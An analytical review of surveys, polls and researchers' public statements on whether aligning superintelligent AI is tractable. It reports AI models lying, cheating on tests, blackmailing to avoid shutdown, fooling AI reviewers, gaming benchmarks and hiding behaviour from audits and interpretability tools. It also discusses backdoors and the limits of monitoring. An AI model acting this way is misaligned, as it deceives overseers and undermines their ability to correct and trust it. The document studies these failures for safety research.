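The Centre for Effective Altruism runs the Summit as a small, invitation-only event for people who lead work on existential risk. The published figures cover the 59 respondents who agreed to have their answers shared.

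Their median estimate of the probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25%. The mean was 34%, and answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The median is far higher than the medians in the AI Impacts surveys, as expected from people who chose to work on this risk.

The organisers' question also didn't mention AI. One respondent was thinking mainly of indirect effects of technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses. Others said that permanent disempowerment might not be a catastrophe if whoever takes over shares human values. The 25% is therefore an even less reliable guide to opinion on alignment than an ordinary P(doom).

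### Where the next dollar should go

The organisers asked whether the community should, "on the current margin", direct more or fewer resources to each of several risks, on a scale from −2 (much less) to +2 (much more). Misaligned AI takeover, in which AI systems seize power against people's intentions, averaged −0.14. AI-enabled human takeover, in which people use AI to seize power, averaged +0.78, and 43 of the 59 respondents wanted more resources for it.

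The 59 respondents leaned only very slightly towards "less" on misaligned AI. Their average of −0.14 is about what would result if eight people had answered "less" and the other 51 had wanted no change. If individual answers typically differ from the average by about one point, chance alone could move the average of a random sample this size by 0.25 points.

The average also combines opposing views from respondents who expected AGI sooner and those who expected it later. The organisers defined AGI as AI that could fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, and the median respondent gave 2033 as the year when there would be a 50% chance of it. Those who said 2032 or earlier, at most 29 people, leaned towards more resources for work on misaligned AI, while those who gave later dates leaned substantially towards fewer. Someone in the later group may favour fewer resources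 because they think the field already has enough time and money to finish the job, or because they think research is premature until the real systems exist. Only the second reason implies doubt that the research is tractable.

Respondents could also choose, from a list of 14 fields, up to three that they thought most need significantly more resources. Only 15%, or about nine people, chose technical AI safety research, which came tenth. If everyone had used all three votes and the votes had been spread evenly, 21% of respondents would have chosen each field. Advocacy, policy and governance, corporate advocacy, and relations between China and the US were chosen most often.

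Answers like these depend on how much money each field already has. Suppose that doubling the budget for technical research would cut the risk of catastrophe by five percentage points, and that doubling the budget for advocacy would cut it by only one. If b is the benefit of a doubling, x the present budget and d the extra money, and every further doubling achieves as much as the last, the extra money reduces the risk by

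b × log₂(1 + d/x)

If technical research has $200 million and advocacy has $20 million, an extra $1 million cuts the risk by 0.036 points when spent on technical research and by 0.070 points when spent on advocacy. A respondent who believed this would give the next dollar to advocacy, even though she thinks doubling technical research would reduce the risk five times as much as doubling advocacy.

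At least one respondent seems to have reasoned this way, writing that all the risks deserve much more support and that their answers reflected which ones seemed most neglected. A shortage of people could have the same effect, because even a very tractable field may have little use for more money if there is nobody to hire. Attendees broadly agreed that a lack of talent, rather than a lack of funding, holds AI safety back.

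A commenter on the results points out that respondents may have interpreted "more" differently. Some may have assumed a fixed total, so that they had to mark some items down to offset those they marked up. Others may have wanted everything to grow. If many people assumed a fixed total, the small negative result for misaligned AI could be a by-product of the large positive result for human takeover.

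### Two disputes in the attendees' memos

Attendees also wrote memos for one another. The organisers summarised the main agreements and disagreements, using a language model to write most of the summary and checking its claims by hand. They didn't report how many people were on each side, so the memos are evidence of a dispute but not of how the field divides.

One dispute is about how well alignment is going. Some attendees think that alignment could be solvable and that developers have largely dealt with the worrying signs in models trained by reinforcement learning. Others think current models are misaligned in ways that would threaten humanity's survival if the models were more capable.

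These views are closer than they sound. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) combines parts of both, arguing that models have become better aligned as they have become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. Suppose a model does something harmful in one of every 1,000 tasks, and its successor in one of every 10,000. The successor is ten times better aligned by this measure, but if people give it 100 times as many tasks, it will do ten times as many harmful things, and each may cause more damage.

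People can only count the harmful actions they recognise, and they may not be able to recognise those of a superintelligence. Transformer quotes the researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who expects that "lots of stuff starts breaking down" once models are far beyond human level. So an attendee could be pleased with today's models and still doubt that the field is on track for superalignment, or be alarmed by today's models but think that more research would fix them.

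The other dispute is whether automated alignment research is a plan or only a prediction. Anyone who expects AI to take over most research will expect it to take over alignment research too, but that expectation is not yet a strategy for making the outcome safe. Some memos treat it as one, while others question whether it is "differential" in any way, meaning different from "build a superintelligence and hope for the best". To answer that objection, a plan would have to specify which work the AI systems do, how people check it, and why this would help alignment more than it speeds up everything else.

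In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith proposes starting with the alignment research that people can evaluate through experiments or formal methods, having AI systems do a huge amount of it, and using the results to help automate "conceptual" alignment research safely. He thinks there is "a real shot" at this, provided people work out how to evaluate what the systems produce. Leike's argument that people can check such work because it is their own field depends on the same condition.

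After the Summit, Anthropic published an experiment relevant to the start of Carlsmith's sequence. AI agents developed training methods to correct ten known alignment failures, such as deception and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear). Like Burns and colleagues, the researchers scored each method by the share of a gap it closed, in this case the gap between the model's original score and a perfect one. The agents' methods beat ideas from experienced researchers, preserved the model's other abilities, and also worked on a model 4.5 times larger.

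The experiment is good evidence that AI systems can do some of the alignment research that is easiest to check. The agents had benchmarks that showed whether a method worked. Conceptual research has no such benchmark, so the memos' sceptics could accept all of the experiment's results and still ask how anyone would evaluate that research.

Some researchers have doubts about automating alignment research but don't reject it. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, a summary of a paper by the alignment team at the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Marie_DB and colleagues (2026) accept that AI research agents may help to align superintelligence. Sequent, a new non-profit with researchers from the same team, is investing heavily in automation, though it says it is unclear whether alignment will be ready in time. It hopes that theory will make automated research easier to judge, because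 a proof is more conclusive than an experiment.

### Did the invitations produce the agreement?

The commenter who raised the problem of a fixed total also objected to the organisers' method. In this account, the organisers invited people partly for sharing a set of ideas, gave them memos by some of the best-known holders of those ideas, polled them, and then presented the results as what "leaders and key thinkers" in AI safety believe. Several widely read memos had argued for giving more priority to the risk of AI-enabled human takeover, and respondents then wanted extra resources for that risk more than for any other.

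An organiser accepted that the event selects for certain views but thought the critic overstated the influence of the reading. The organisers highlighted some memos at the start but soon began ranking them by attendees' votes, and some highlighted memos got fewer votes than ones that weren't highlighted. Many attendees had probably thought about these questions for a long time, and the organiser believed, without complete data, that many had answered the survey before reading the memos or seeing the full agenda.

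The objection to the reading list is therefore unresolved. The organisers could test it by comparing answers from before and after the memos came out. The organiser largely conceded the objection to the invitations. The critic guessed that the people invited represent about 30% of thinking about existential risk and AI safety. If that means 30% of people, the 73% who wanted more resources for work on AI-enabled human takeover would correspond to between 22% and 92% of the whole community, depending on what the other 70% think.

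Another commenter named five groups that the invitation list might have neglected, including people around MIRI, academic machine learning researchers and people at Anthropic. An attendee replied that about two and a half of the five were decently represented. Leaving out both MIRI's pessimists and the many academics who are less worried would make the community look more united than it is, even if it barely moved the average, because the two groups are at opposite ends of the debate.

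### The CaML polls

CaML recruited more openly. In June, *Community Polls on Alignment Controversies* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and Woodward, 2026) put seven statements to readers of the Effective Altruism Forum. In the second round, a panel of 14 researchers privately rated 14 statements, and from 30 July forum readers could vote on the same statements and one more. CaML's *What is the Alignment Community Thinking?* reports 1,444 votes across the 15 statements in this round, an average of about 96 per statement.

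The scale ran from −5 (strong disagreement) to +5 (strong agreement). For each statement, CaML calculated the average answer, which it calls the "lean", and the standard deviation, which measures how much the answers varied.

### What 84% agreed to

The statement most relevant to superalignment concerned mechanistic interpretability, the study of how models work inside. Looking inside a superintelligent system might let people catch it deceiving them even if they can't judge it by what it does. Voters rated the claim that "deceptive AIs will be able to hide unwanted behaviours" from interpretability tools, for example by spreading them across several parts of the network. In the community, 84% of votes were on the agreeing side. The panel's lean was only +0.4, with a standard deviation of 2.6.

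CaML describes the panel as more evenly split than the community, and it probably was. But the two figures aren't directly comparable, because 84% is a share of voters and +0.4 is an average. If nine panellists averaged +2 and five averaged −2.5, the panel would also average +0.4, yet 64% of it would have agreed. The average is also very uncertain with only 14 people. Even in a random sample with this much spread, the margin of error would be about 1.4 points in either direction.

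The meaning of the 84% depends on details that the statement left open. CaML defined deceptive AIs as those trying to hide features of themselves, and asked voters to think about roughly the next two years. The statement did not specify which tools these AIs have to fool, how often they have to succeed, or what precautions their developers take. One panellist thought that AI systems could hide their behaviour only if developers applied strong training pressure or gave the systems a great deal of influence over training. Another expected a cat-and-mouse game. A community voter doubted that current systems could do it but guessed that future ones would learn to control more and more of their own activity, which may not happen within two years.

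Agreement also doesn't imply that research is futile. In *Community polls on alignment controversies II*, the voter Vakus Drake says successful hiding is the default outcome but isn't guaranteed, and that people can help prevent it, which is close to saying the problem is tractable. Others may have agreed because they think nothing can be done, and the poll doesn't distinguish their votes from his. CaML's report makes the result harder to interpret by describing it as agreement that deceptive AIs "will evade" the tools, which is a stronger claim than that they will be able to evade them.

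Voters could also have misread the scale. CaML told them that "% agree" meant the probability they gave to the statement. In the June comments, Tidmarsh had explained that "30% disagree" would mean "probably not", so someone who thought a statement had a 30% chance of being true would belong on the disagreeing side. But a voter who followed CaML's instruction literally would mark "30% agree" and count towards the 84%. Nobody knows how many voters did this, if any.

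A vote in the middle of the scale can mean a balanced opinion or no opinion, and voters who know nothing about interpretability may also skip the statement. CaML acknowledges that it can't tell these cases apart, and they can change the headline figure a great deal. For example, if 63 of 100 readers agree, 12 disagree and 25 have no idea, the share of votes in agreement will be 84% if those 25 skip the statement and 63% if they all choose the middle.

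### Why the panel is a poor yardstick

The panel was less pessimistic about interpretability than the community, but this doesn't necessarily mean that experts in interpretability are less pessimistic. The panel includes a researcher at Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability, but also Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, and researchers at animal advocacy organisations. CaML says that most of the 14 panel members focus on s-risks, the risks of suffering on an astronomical scale.

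Howie Lempel objected in the comments that CaML had understated this by mentioning it only among the caveats at the end. He counted about five panellists who work mainly on animal welfare or digital sentience, and at least two more with an unusual focus on suffering. That is half the panel, but hardly anyone would say that half of core alignment researchers work on such topics. CaML called the criticism fair and offered to make the point clearer at the top of the report.

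The panel's focus on suffering matters most for statements about animals or s-risks, where it could directly affect the answers. For statements about interpretability tools, it is less clear which way this focus would push opinion. The more relevant problem is that many panellists are not specialists in the subject, so the difference between the panel and the community can't show how expertise affects opinion. The two groups also saw slightly different versions of the statements, because CaML added clarifications after the panel gave feedback.

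The community vote has its own bias because people could vote only on the Effective Altruism Forum, although CaML also advertised the polls on LessWrong and in an open thread on Astral Codex Ten. This is a convenience sample, like AE Studio's, but CaML's voters didn't have to work on alignment.

### How precise should a question be?

Vasco Grilo commented on the July round but declined to answer it because his responses could range from strong disagreement to strong agreement depending on definitions. He suggested clarifying each question until it could appear on Metaculus, a forecasting site that requires exact rules for resolving questions. He accepted that fewer people would then take part, but he would put very little weight on the results as they stood. He also didn't trust forecasts that people make in a few minutes about such hard questions.

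Jonah Woodward of CaML replied that he would think about how specific to make future questions, but that added clarification may make the polls less accessible. CaML had asked for less than five minutes of people's time and wanted above all to start a discussion. The polls achieved that, drawing more than 100 comments in the second round, many of which showed how voters had understood the questions. Drake reported changing an answer considerably after learning from someone else's comment what CaML had meant.

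Grilo's objection rules out reading the 84% as a forecast, but his remedy would be hard to apply to superalignment. A Metaculus-style version of the interpretability statement could name a tool, a model, a test and a date, so researchers could find out who was right. It is hard to write a rule for deciding whether alignment has succeeded when people can no longer check the superintelligence's work. An easier improvement would be to keep the short statement and ask voters which of two or three meanings they had in mind.

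### The statements closest to superalignment

None of CaML's 22 statements was about the tractability of aligning superintelligent systems, although some used similar words. In June, voters rated the statement that research into digital mind suffering is "sufficiently tractable to work on". One voter asked whether the risk of such research backfiring should count against its tractability. Tidmarsh thought it could, because people who can't tell whether their work helps or harms may reasonably decide not to do it. On this view, a field can advance quickly and still be intractable, which isn't how O'Brien and colleagues used the word.

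In the second round, voters rated the claim that s-risk research is making good progress and is "on track". Only 3 of 73 agreed, and the panel also leaned towards disagreement. The result resembles AE Studio's finding about alignment, but some respondents said that s-risk researchers get little feedback on whether they are succeeding. Alignment researchers can at least run experiments on current models.

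The June statement that "robust alignment requires alignment-relevant intervention during pretraining" was more relevant. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns from a huge amount of text, before developers train it to behave as they want. Michael Dickens, later one of the panellists, commented that he didn't expect any current approach to alignment to work. Jasmine Brazilek of CaML replied that "disagree" was meant to cover both people who think later training is sufficient and people who think the field needs new paradigms. A "disagree" answer could therefore have come from someone who considers alignment nearly solved or from someone who thinks researchers have to start again.

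Tidmarsh also called "robust alignment" a deliberately vague term, which each voter could interpret according to how hard they think alignment is. Dawn Drescher, another future panellist, had pointed out that some people she talks to use "alignment" for a sophisticated theoretical achievement that nobody yet knows how to reach, while others mean only that an AI tries to act roughly as a well-intentioned person would. These people could disagree about whether alignment is feasible even if they agree about what AI systems will do.

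*What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence*, a more recent survey by the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), covers a different profession. Most respondents expect AGI-like systems within a few years and superintelligence soon afterwards. Over half put the risk of humans losing control of AI, with potentially catastrophic results, at or above the level they consider acceptable. That answer depends on how much risk they tolerate, so a respondent could be confident in alignment research and still find a 1% chance of catastrophe too high.

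## What alignment researchers say in public, 2022 to 2026

In essays, interviews and posts, alignment researchers can explain why they expect superalignment to succeed or fail, which a poll answer leaves out. Jan Leike is the most useful one to follow, because he has answered roughly the same question since 2022, at two companies. He has always thought the problem is tractable but has never claimed that anyone has solved it. In 2023 he gave a date by which he hoped to solve it, but his 2026 essay doesn't include one. His critics mostly doubt that people could trust alignment research done by AI, or that the research would come in time.

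### Leike's case in 2022

Leike worked at OpenAI when he published *Why I’m optimistic about our alignment approach* in December 2022. He gave five reasons:

- Language models pick up a lot about human values from text, and experiments in aligning them had gone better than he expected.
- People don't need a permanent solution, only an AI system that makes more alignment progress than they can.
- Evaluating work is easier than producing it.
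- Researchers had working systems and ways to measure them, so they could improve them step by step.
- Language models would become smart enough to do useful alignment research.

The plan depends most on the claim about evaluation. If people can check research much faster than they can do it, they can leave the research to AI. Leike's best evidence came from an experiment at the NeurIPS conference, in which separate committees reviewed the same papers. The committees agreed on whether to accept a paper 77% of the time, even though a paper takes over 1,000 hours to write and only about 12 to review.

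Much of that agreement could arise by chance. If each committee accepted a quarter of the papers at random, which is roughly the conference's usual rate, they would still agree on 0.25² + 0.75² = 62.5% of them. The actual figure of 77% is (77 − 62.5)/(100 − 62.5), or about 39%, of the way from chance to perfect agreement. So reviewers do notice something about quality, as Leike says, but two committees can also agree because they miss the same things.

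Leike himself listed exceptions. Shoppers can't tell whether a nutritional supplement works, so the market is full of bad ones. A malicious AI could plant a backdoor in a model by controlling only the random numbers used in training, and a reviewer who had never heard of this trick would miss the backdoor.

He also answered the objection that an AI able to do alignment research could do any machine learning research, and so would speed up AI development in general. He thought that other people would automate that research anyway, and that once computers did most of the research, a company whose alignment methods fell short could give alignment more computing power. This assumes that the company's leaders would agree.

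### Four years and a fifth of the computing power

In July 2023, OpenAI made the plan a company project and promised it 20% of the computing power the company had secured by then, spread over four years. Leike gave the deadline as mid-2027 in an interview for AXRP, *Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023).

The team would first train an automated alignment researcher, partly by having AI systems help people evaluate other AI systems. It would then search automatically for bad behaviour and suspicious patterns inside the model. Finally, it would train some models to be misaligned on purpose and check whether its methods caught them. The team also wanted to study how models generalise from tasks people can supervise to tasks they can't. In 2022 Leike had warned that relying mainly on such generalisation would be "flying blind".

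Leike told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers advice organisation, that the approach was "pretty likely going to work". This comes close to saying the field was on track, but in its announcement OpenAI had based its optimism on "a focused, concerted effort", and it then made less of an effort than it had promised.

*OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team never received close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly turned down its requests for chips. One said nobody had told the team whether it would get 5% a year or very little until a large final instalment. Leike resigned in May 2024, shortly after Ilya Sutskever left, and OpenAI disbanded the team of about 25. Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes struggled for computing power.

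He was complaining about the company's priorities and had not lost faith in the research. His 2023 forecast is hard to score because the team lasted less than a year and never had the resources the forecast assumed. Research leaders' views on whether the field is on track depend partly on the funding they expect.

### "Increasingly looks solvable"

By January 2026 Leike was at Anthropic, where he wrote *Alignment is not solved*. Its subtitle is "But it increasingly looks solvable".

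The essay begins in early 2025, when models trained heavily with reinforcement learning were cheating on programming tests and lying. In experiments, most of them would blackmail people to avoid being shut down. Leike wrote his colleagues a worried memo that he now says "didn't age well".

He changed his mind mainly because of automated audits. In each audit, one AI system receives a scenario, such as a shopping assistant on the dark web, and tries to get the model under test to misbehave. Another judges the transcript. Anthropic's models from September and November 2025 did much better than those from May, and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 did about as well as the best of them. Fairly simple additions to the training data had nearly eliminated one group of failures, which includes blackmail.

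A model could pass an audit by recognising that it is being tested and behaving well only then. Leike's team found that some of the training data made Claude Opus 4.5 more likely to notice tests. Without that data, the model noticed tests less and also behaved better, so he thinks test awareness explains little of the improvement. When a reader asked whether training was only hiding the symptoms, Leike replied that he would be sceptical too if audits were the only evidence, and pointed to interpretability tools and the millions of people who use the models every day.

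Other researchers are less reassured. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* finds that AI systems sometimes convince AI reviewers that unfinished work is complete, occasionally even when the reviewers have instructions to look for that kind of cheating. This is worrying for any audit that uses an AI judge. After Claude models broke into real companies' systems during misconfigured security tests, Anthropic admitted that its audits before release had given it no warning of misalignment this severe.

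Audits can measure the trend correctly and still miss rare failures. If a model does something terrible in one of every 10,000 situations, an audit of 1,000 situations has about a 90% chance of missing it.

Leike says that superalignment is unsolved. He writes that once people no longer understand what a model is doing, improving it would feel like raising the score on a test that they can't look at and don't fully trust. His team spent much of 2025 on "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear standard for a good answer. It made little progress and doesn't really know why. This complicates the plan, because he accepts that alignment research is itself a hard fuzzy task.

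He proposes making as much of the research as possible gradable. Researchers can score weak-to-strong training by the share of the performance gap it recovers, and they can use audits to score the alignment of current models. Where good judgement is still necessary, AI systems could try many ideas, keep the interesting results and replicate them several times. One reader objected that the recovered gap is easy to calculate but doesn't reflect the hard problem researchers want to study.

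Leike argues that if humans could work out how to align superintelligence, a trustworthy human-level AI researcher could too. The goal then narrows from aligning a superintelligence to building that researcher. The essay assumes, without argument, that the problem is solvable in principle.

Leike offers evidence that AI that can do research is getting close. Claude went from writing little of his team's research code to nearly all of it during 2025. In an informal poll, alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their staff to keep their AI tools. This is good evidence that AI helps with engineering, which is most of the team's work, but weaker evidence about AI's judgement. Leike says he is more optimistic than ever, but warns that AI development may speed up and leave little time for the hard part of alignment.

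### The argument over correlated errors

The alignment researcher Jacob Pfau wrote the most substantial reply to the essay, a comment arguing that human science corrects itself because separate groups make different mistakes and criticise each other. If copies of one model do most of the research, he wrote, they will tend to make the same mistakes and overlook them. Checking only the difficult decisions wouldn't help much, because even routine work involves many small judgement calls, such as what to plot or which pattern to mention. And as models go beyond what people have written about, their judgement will increasingly depend on which answers raters happened to like.

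Leike agreed that correlated errors are a worry. He expects people to keep evaluating the important results for a while, and to adjust the models' instructions when they find such errors. He thinks most of the small judgement calls don't matter much. He also thinks a human-level automated researcher wouldn't need judgement far beyond a human's, so companies could train it on examples from alignment researchers. He would leave the problem of getting well past human level "for the automated researcher to figure out".

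Pfau answered that models will read and write so much research that they develop intuitions people can't follow about what is promising. People would then have to let the models steer the research or give up much of its speed.

Leike's reply works for errors that people eventually notice. In May 2026, Pfau and three co-authors from the UK's AI Security Institute published a fuller argument about errors that people don't notice. Bowkis and colleagues imagine a chain in which each generation of AI helps judge whether the next is secretly pursuing its own goal. Even if none of these systems tries to sabotage the work, the final safety assessment can be badly wrong, because reviewers may miss mistakes in the evidence, or people may treat sound pieces of evidence as more independent than they are.

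Suppose a company runs ten tests on a dangerous model, and each has a 50% chance of missing the danger. If the tests are independent, the chance that all ten miss it is 0.5¹⁰, or about one in 1,000. But if there is a 10% chance that all ten rest on the same false assumption and fail together, the chance is at least one in ten. A company that assumed the tests were independent would underestimate the risk by a factor of about 100, and more tests of the same kind wouldn't help.

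Bowkis and colleagues expect this to be worse with AI researchers than with human ones. Training rewards work that reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain are the ones reviewers can't spot. AI systems also make mistakes that no person would think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can see it. Humans share errors too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed that light travels through an invisible "aether", until experiments and a better theory proved them wrong. Alignment researchers may not get such a correction, because the experiment that proves them wrong could be the release of a misaligned superintelligence.

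The dispute is largely about how well people can judge alignment research. If they judge it well, Leike's plan replaces a problem whose solutions nobody can check with one whose solutions people can check. If their judgement is systematically wrong, the plan could make people much more confident without making AI safer. The 2022 evidence about conference reviewers doesn't settle this, because it measured whether reviewers agreed, not whether they were right. Bowkis and colleagues think the leading ideas for training AI on fuzzy tasks still have serious gaps, but they want researchers to find better methods and don't conclude that the problem is intractable.

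*Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*, a note for the institute's alignment team, argues that alignment research may have few tasks whose results people can safely test by trying them out. If so, automation could speed up alignment research and still leave the field less on track, because everything else would speed up more.

### What automated researchers could do by August 2026

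Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) described an attempt to have Claude work on scalable oversight. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) later reported an experiment on ten known alignment failures in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. Their experiment is the best test so far of Leike's claim about gradable research.

For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the literature, proposed a method, used it to train a small model for about half an hour, and posted the result on a forum the others could read. Each method's score was the geometric mean of its results on three to five benchmarks, so a method that closed 80% of the gap on one benchmark and none of it on another scored zero. For all ten failures, the agents' top method beat the untrained model on a further benchmark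 that the agents never saw.

Chen and colleagues compared the agents with 28 safety researchers, who had up to eight hours to develop an idea. On average, the agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the agents could learn from about 150 scored attempts while the humans submitted an idea without seeing any results, and because the best of 150 noisy scores is partly luck. In its summary, Anthropic reports that Claude closed 85% of the deception gap, compared with 20% for human researchers. The human figure is the average for all the human proposals, and Claude's best method did only 20% better than the best of them.

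Pfau's objection is relevant here because the agents' ideas were very similar: 98% of their methods against sycophancy used the same published technique, and 95% of those against power-seeking were of one type. This did no visible harm, because a shared mistake would have shown up as a low benchmark score, but a fuzzy task would have no such score.

Chen and colleagues also found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. The monitor that confirmed these cases was also Claude Opus 4.8, so it might have shared some of the agents' blind spots.

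In the part of the study closest to Leike's goal, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to align an early version of the slightly more capable Opus 4.8. After about 60 hours, its best solution scored 65% on the audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had received all of Anthropic's alignment training. The plan calls for a small step up in capability like this one. However, Sonnet 5 had been working to raise its score on this kind of audit, which covered only the ten failures. People can also still understand what both models do.

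The results make Leike's claim about alignment research that can be graded considerably more convincing, though Chen and colleagues say the results may not carry over to research that is hard to supervise. They also worry that alignment could improve more slowly than other abilities, because some failures may appear only after a model has worked for days.

### Other named positions

Leike is more optimistic than many alignment researchers, according to a TIME profile published while he worked at OpenAI.

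Evan Hubinger, who also works on alignment at Anthropic, calls most current language models "pretty well aligned" in his essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*. In September 2026 he admitted that the company had no plan yet for superintelligence. Leike's essay sounds more optimistic, but it also calls the hard part unsolved and doesn't promise that anyone will solve it in time. Singh quotes Hubinger's explanation that he is worried about AI systems improving themselves, which Anthropic says is happening faster than it expected. That is a reason to doubt that the research will be finished in time, but not that it can succeed. Singh also quotes Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, who wrote that no lab has solved alignment and monitoring "to a sufficient degree".

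Adrià Garriga-Alonso is the most clearly optimistic that there is enough time to solve alignment. He quit his safety job because he thinks current strategies will be enough. In writing quoted by Transformer, he argues that AI progress has been smooth and that no single new model will give its owner a decisive advantage, so people can fail at alignment many times and learn from it. Eliezer Yudkowsky still fears that there won't be enough time for trial and error.

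For others, the answer depends on politics. Stuart Russell thinks safe, aligned AI is possible but that companies won't build it without regulation. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research writes that risk is "very elastic to how much people try", and that international coordination and heavy investment in safety could lower the existential risk from misalignment to 7%.

In *Quick takes on “AI is easy to control”*, Nate Soares, Yudkowsky's co-author, accepts that people could probably work out what goes on inside AI systems and that this should eventually teach them how to align such systems. But he strongly expects them to learn how to make the systems much more capable first. To achieve alignment this way, they would have to stop improving AI just as that became cheaper and easier.

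Roman Yampolskiy is known for arguing that people can't fully control advanced AI. One of his arguments uses Rice's theorem, by which no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. But engineers don't have to deal with every possible program, and can try to build one whose behaviour they can verify. Yampolskiy agreed with this in a comment signed "Roman" under Leike's 2022 essay. He wrote that he and Leike see similar difficulties but make very different predictions, especially for "the next 4 years", and that he was struggling to find evidence of sufficient progress. At least in this exchange, he relied less on a proof of impossibility than on a judgement about the research's progress.

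In a talk summarised in FAR.AI's *San Diego Alignment Workshop 2025* (2025), Yoshua Bengio proposed building "Scientist AI", a system that would make predictions without having goals, much as the laws of physics do. Its training data would separate verified facts from things people have merely claimed, so that people could trust the system wasn't lying when it was confident of something.

Some people reject the premise that today's AI will lead to superintelligence. Yann LeCun, who shared the Turing Award with Bengio, has argued for years that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence. Like the AAAI members' doubts about scaling, his view is a reason to expect little from experiments on today's models, but it doesn't imply that superalignment is impossible. Amjad Masad, the head of the software company Replit, told Olson in *Some Anthropic engineers think AI might end us. Why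 race ahead?* that AI agents won't be that much better than humans.

The table sorts these statements by the four claims. A question mark means the answer is an inference, and a dash means the statements don't address the claim.

| Speaker | Arrival | Solvable in principle | Tractable | On track |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leike, 2023 | Possibly this decade | Yes | Yes | Probably, with the promised effort |
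| Leike, 2026 | Yes? | Increasingly looks so | Yes | No guarantee |
| Hubinger, 2026 | Yes? | – | – | Not clearly |
| Garriga-Alonso | – | Yes | Present methods are enough | Yes |
| Greenblatt | Yes? | Yes? | Yes | Depends on effort |
| Russell | – | Yes | – | Not without regulation |
| Soares | Yes? | Yes, eventually | Depends on the definition | No |
| Yampolskiy | – | No | No? | No |
| Bengio | – | Yes?, with another design | Yes? | – |
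| Masad | No? | – | – | – |

Several entries could reasonably be different. Soares thinks research would teach people something about alignment, which makes the problem tractable in the narrow sense. But he thinks it would also bring more dangerous systems sooner, and someone who counts that against tractability would enter "no".

Garriga-Alonso sees "no point" in more speculative alignment work, but someone who considered the problem hopeless might say the same. Bengio's entry depends on whether a superhuman predictor without goals counts as a solution to superalignment or a way to avoid needing one.

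### What the speakers stand to gain

Each time Leike expressed optimism about the work, he was leading it, and in 2023 he was also hiring for it. He kept his opinion after leaving OpenAI on bad terms, so his employer's interests probably don't explain it, but the years he has spent on the plan might.

Anthropic's interests are less clear. Olson reports that the company is preparing to go public at a valuation of up to $2 trillion. Confidence in alignment would reassure investors, but warnings about superintelligence also promote the product as powerful. Hubinger's admission that there is no plan is difficult to explain as marketing because it gives customers and regulators a reason to hesitate. It therefore deserves somewhat more weight than a reassuring statement from the same company would.

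Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in 2025, and a book with that title sells better if they sound certain. But Soares posted his argument about the order of discoveries in 2023, so the book can't be why he believes it. Masad's company uses Anthropic's models to help customers write software, and it benefits if people find AI useful and not too frightening.

People who resign usually give something up, which makes them seem sincere, but their public statements overrepresent dissatisfied staff. Jacob Coxon, whose resignation from Anthropic prompted Hubinger's statement, had worked on pretraining. CBS News' *Anthropic researcher says more than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans"* quotes his complaint that OpenAI and Anthropic are "gambling with our lives". He is criticizing the companies' behavior, which leaves open whether alignment research works. Joe Benton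 worked closer to the subject, as manager of Anthropic's scalable oversight team. After leaving, he called for more transparency and for independent safeguards, according to The New Indian Express' *Second Anthropic insider raises alarm over AI race to superintelligence* (2026).

Alarming resignations also get more attention. According to Olson, Coxon's post was viewed nearly 150 million times. Garriga-Alonso left his job because he had become less worried, and hardly anyone outside the field heard about it. Singh reports that most researchers who responded publicly to Coxon agreed with him, but those who disagreed had less reason to post.

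Most researchers say nothing in public, some with good reason. Kahn reports that until May 2024, OpenAI told departing employees they would lose their equity unless they signed an agreement not to criticise the company. Sam Altman, its chief executive, said that OpenAI had never enforced this and was changing the terms. Kahn's sources still asked for anonymity because they feared losing their jobs or shares. The table has nine speakers, not all of them alignment researchers. Even if all nine were among the roughly 600 full-time researchers Transformer counted in 2025, they would make up only 1.5% of that group. They are in the table because they are well known or because a journalist called them.

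## Joint letters, papers and reports on superintelligence

A joint letter can represent far more people than a handful of prominent speakers can, but everyone signs the same text. Since October 2025, tens of thousands of people have called for a prohibition on superintelligence, more than 1,300 employees of AI companies have asked for the means to slow AI down, and groups of well-known researchers have published joint papers and reports. Signing or co-writing these documents doesn't commit anyone to a view on whether research can align a superintelligent system. The clearest claim on that question is in an essay by one person, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei, and the company heads who endorsed the essay may not have had that claim in mind.

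A signature shows that someone chose to sign a text, but not why, how strongly they felt, or which sentence they would have changed. Nobody counts the people who read the text and didn't sign it. Some of them disagreed, some disliked a single word, and some never sign letters.

### A prohibition with a condition

The Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, published its *Statement on Superintelligence* in October 2025. Signers "call for a prohibition on the development of superintelligence", to last until there is "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and firm public support.

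The first condition is about what scientists believe, much like OpenAI's 2023 footnote about convincing the machine learning and safety community. Signing the same text amounts to asking for a ten-year ban if the signer expects the consensus in ten years, or a permanent ban if the signer thinks superalignment is impossible. People may also refuse to sign for reasons unrelated to alignment, such as believing that no government could enforce the ban.

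Hardin (2026), in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*, quotes signers whose reasons differ in just this way.

| Signer | Reason for signing | What it implies about alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio, AI researcher | Scientists must first work out how to design AI that can't harm people | Solvable in principle, and worth researching |
| Stuart Russell, AI researcher | Developers should have to provide adequate safety measures | Leaves open whether they can |
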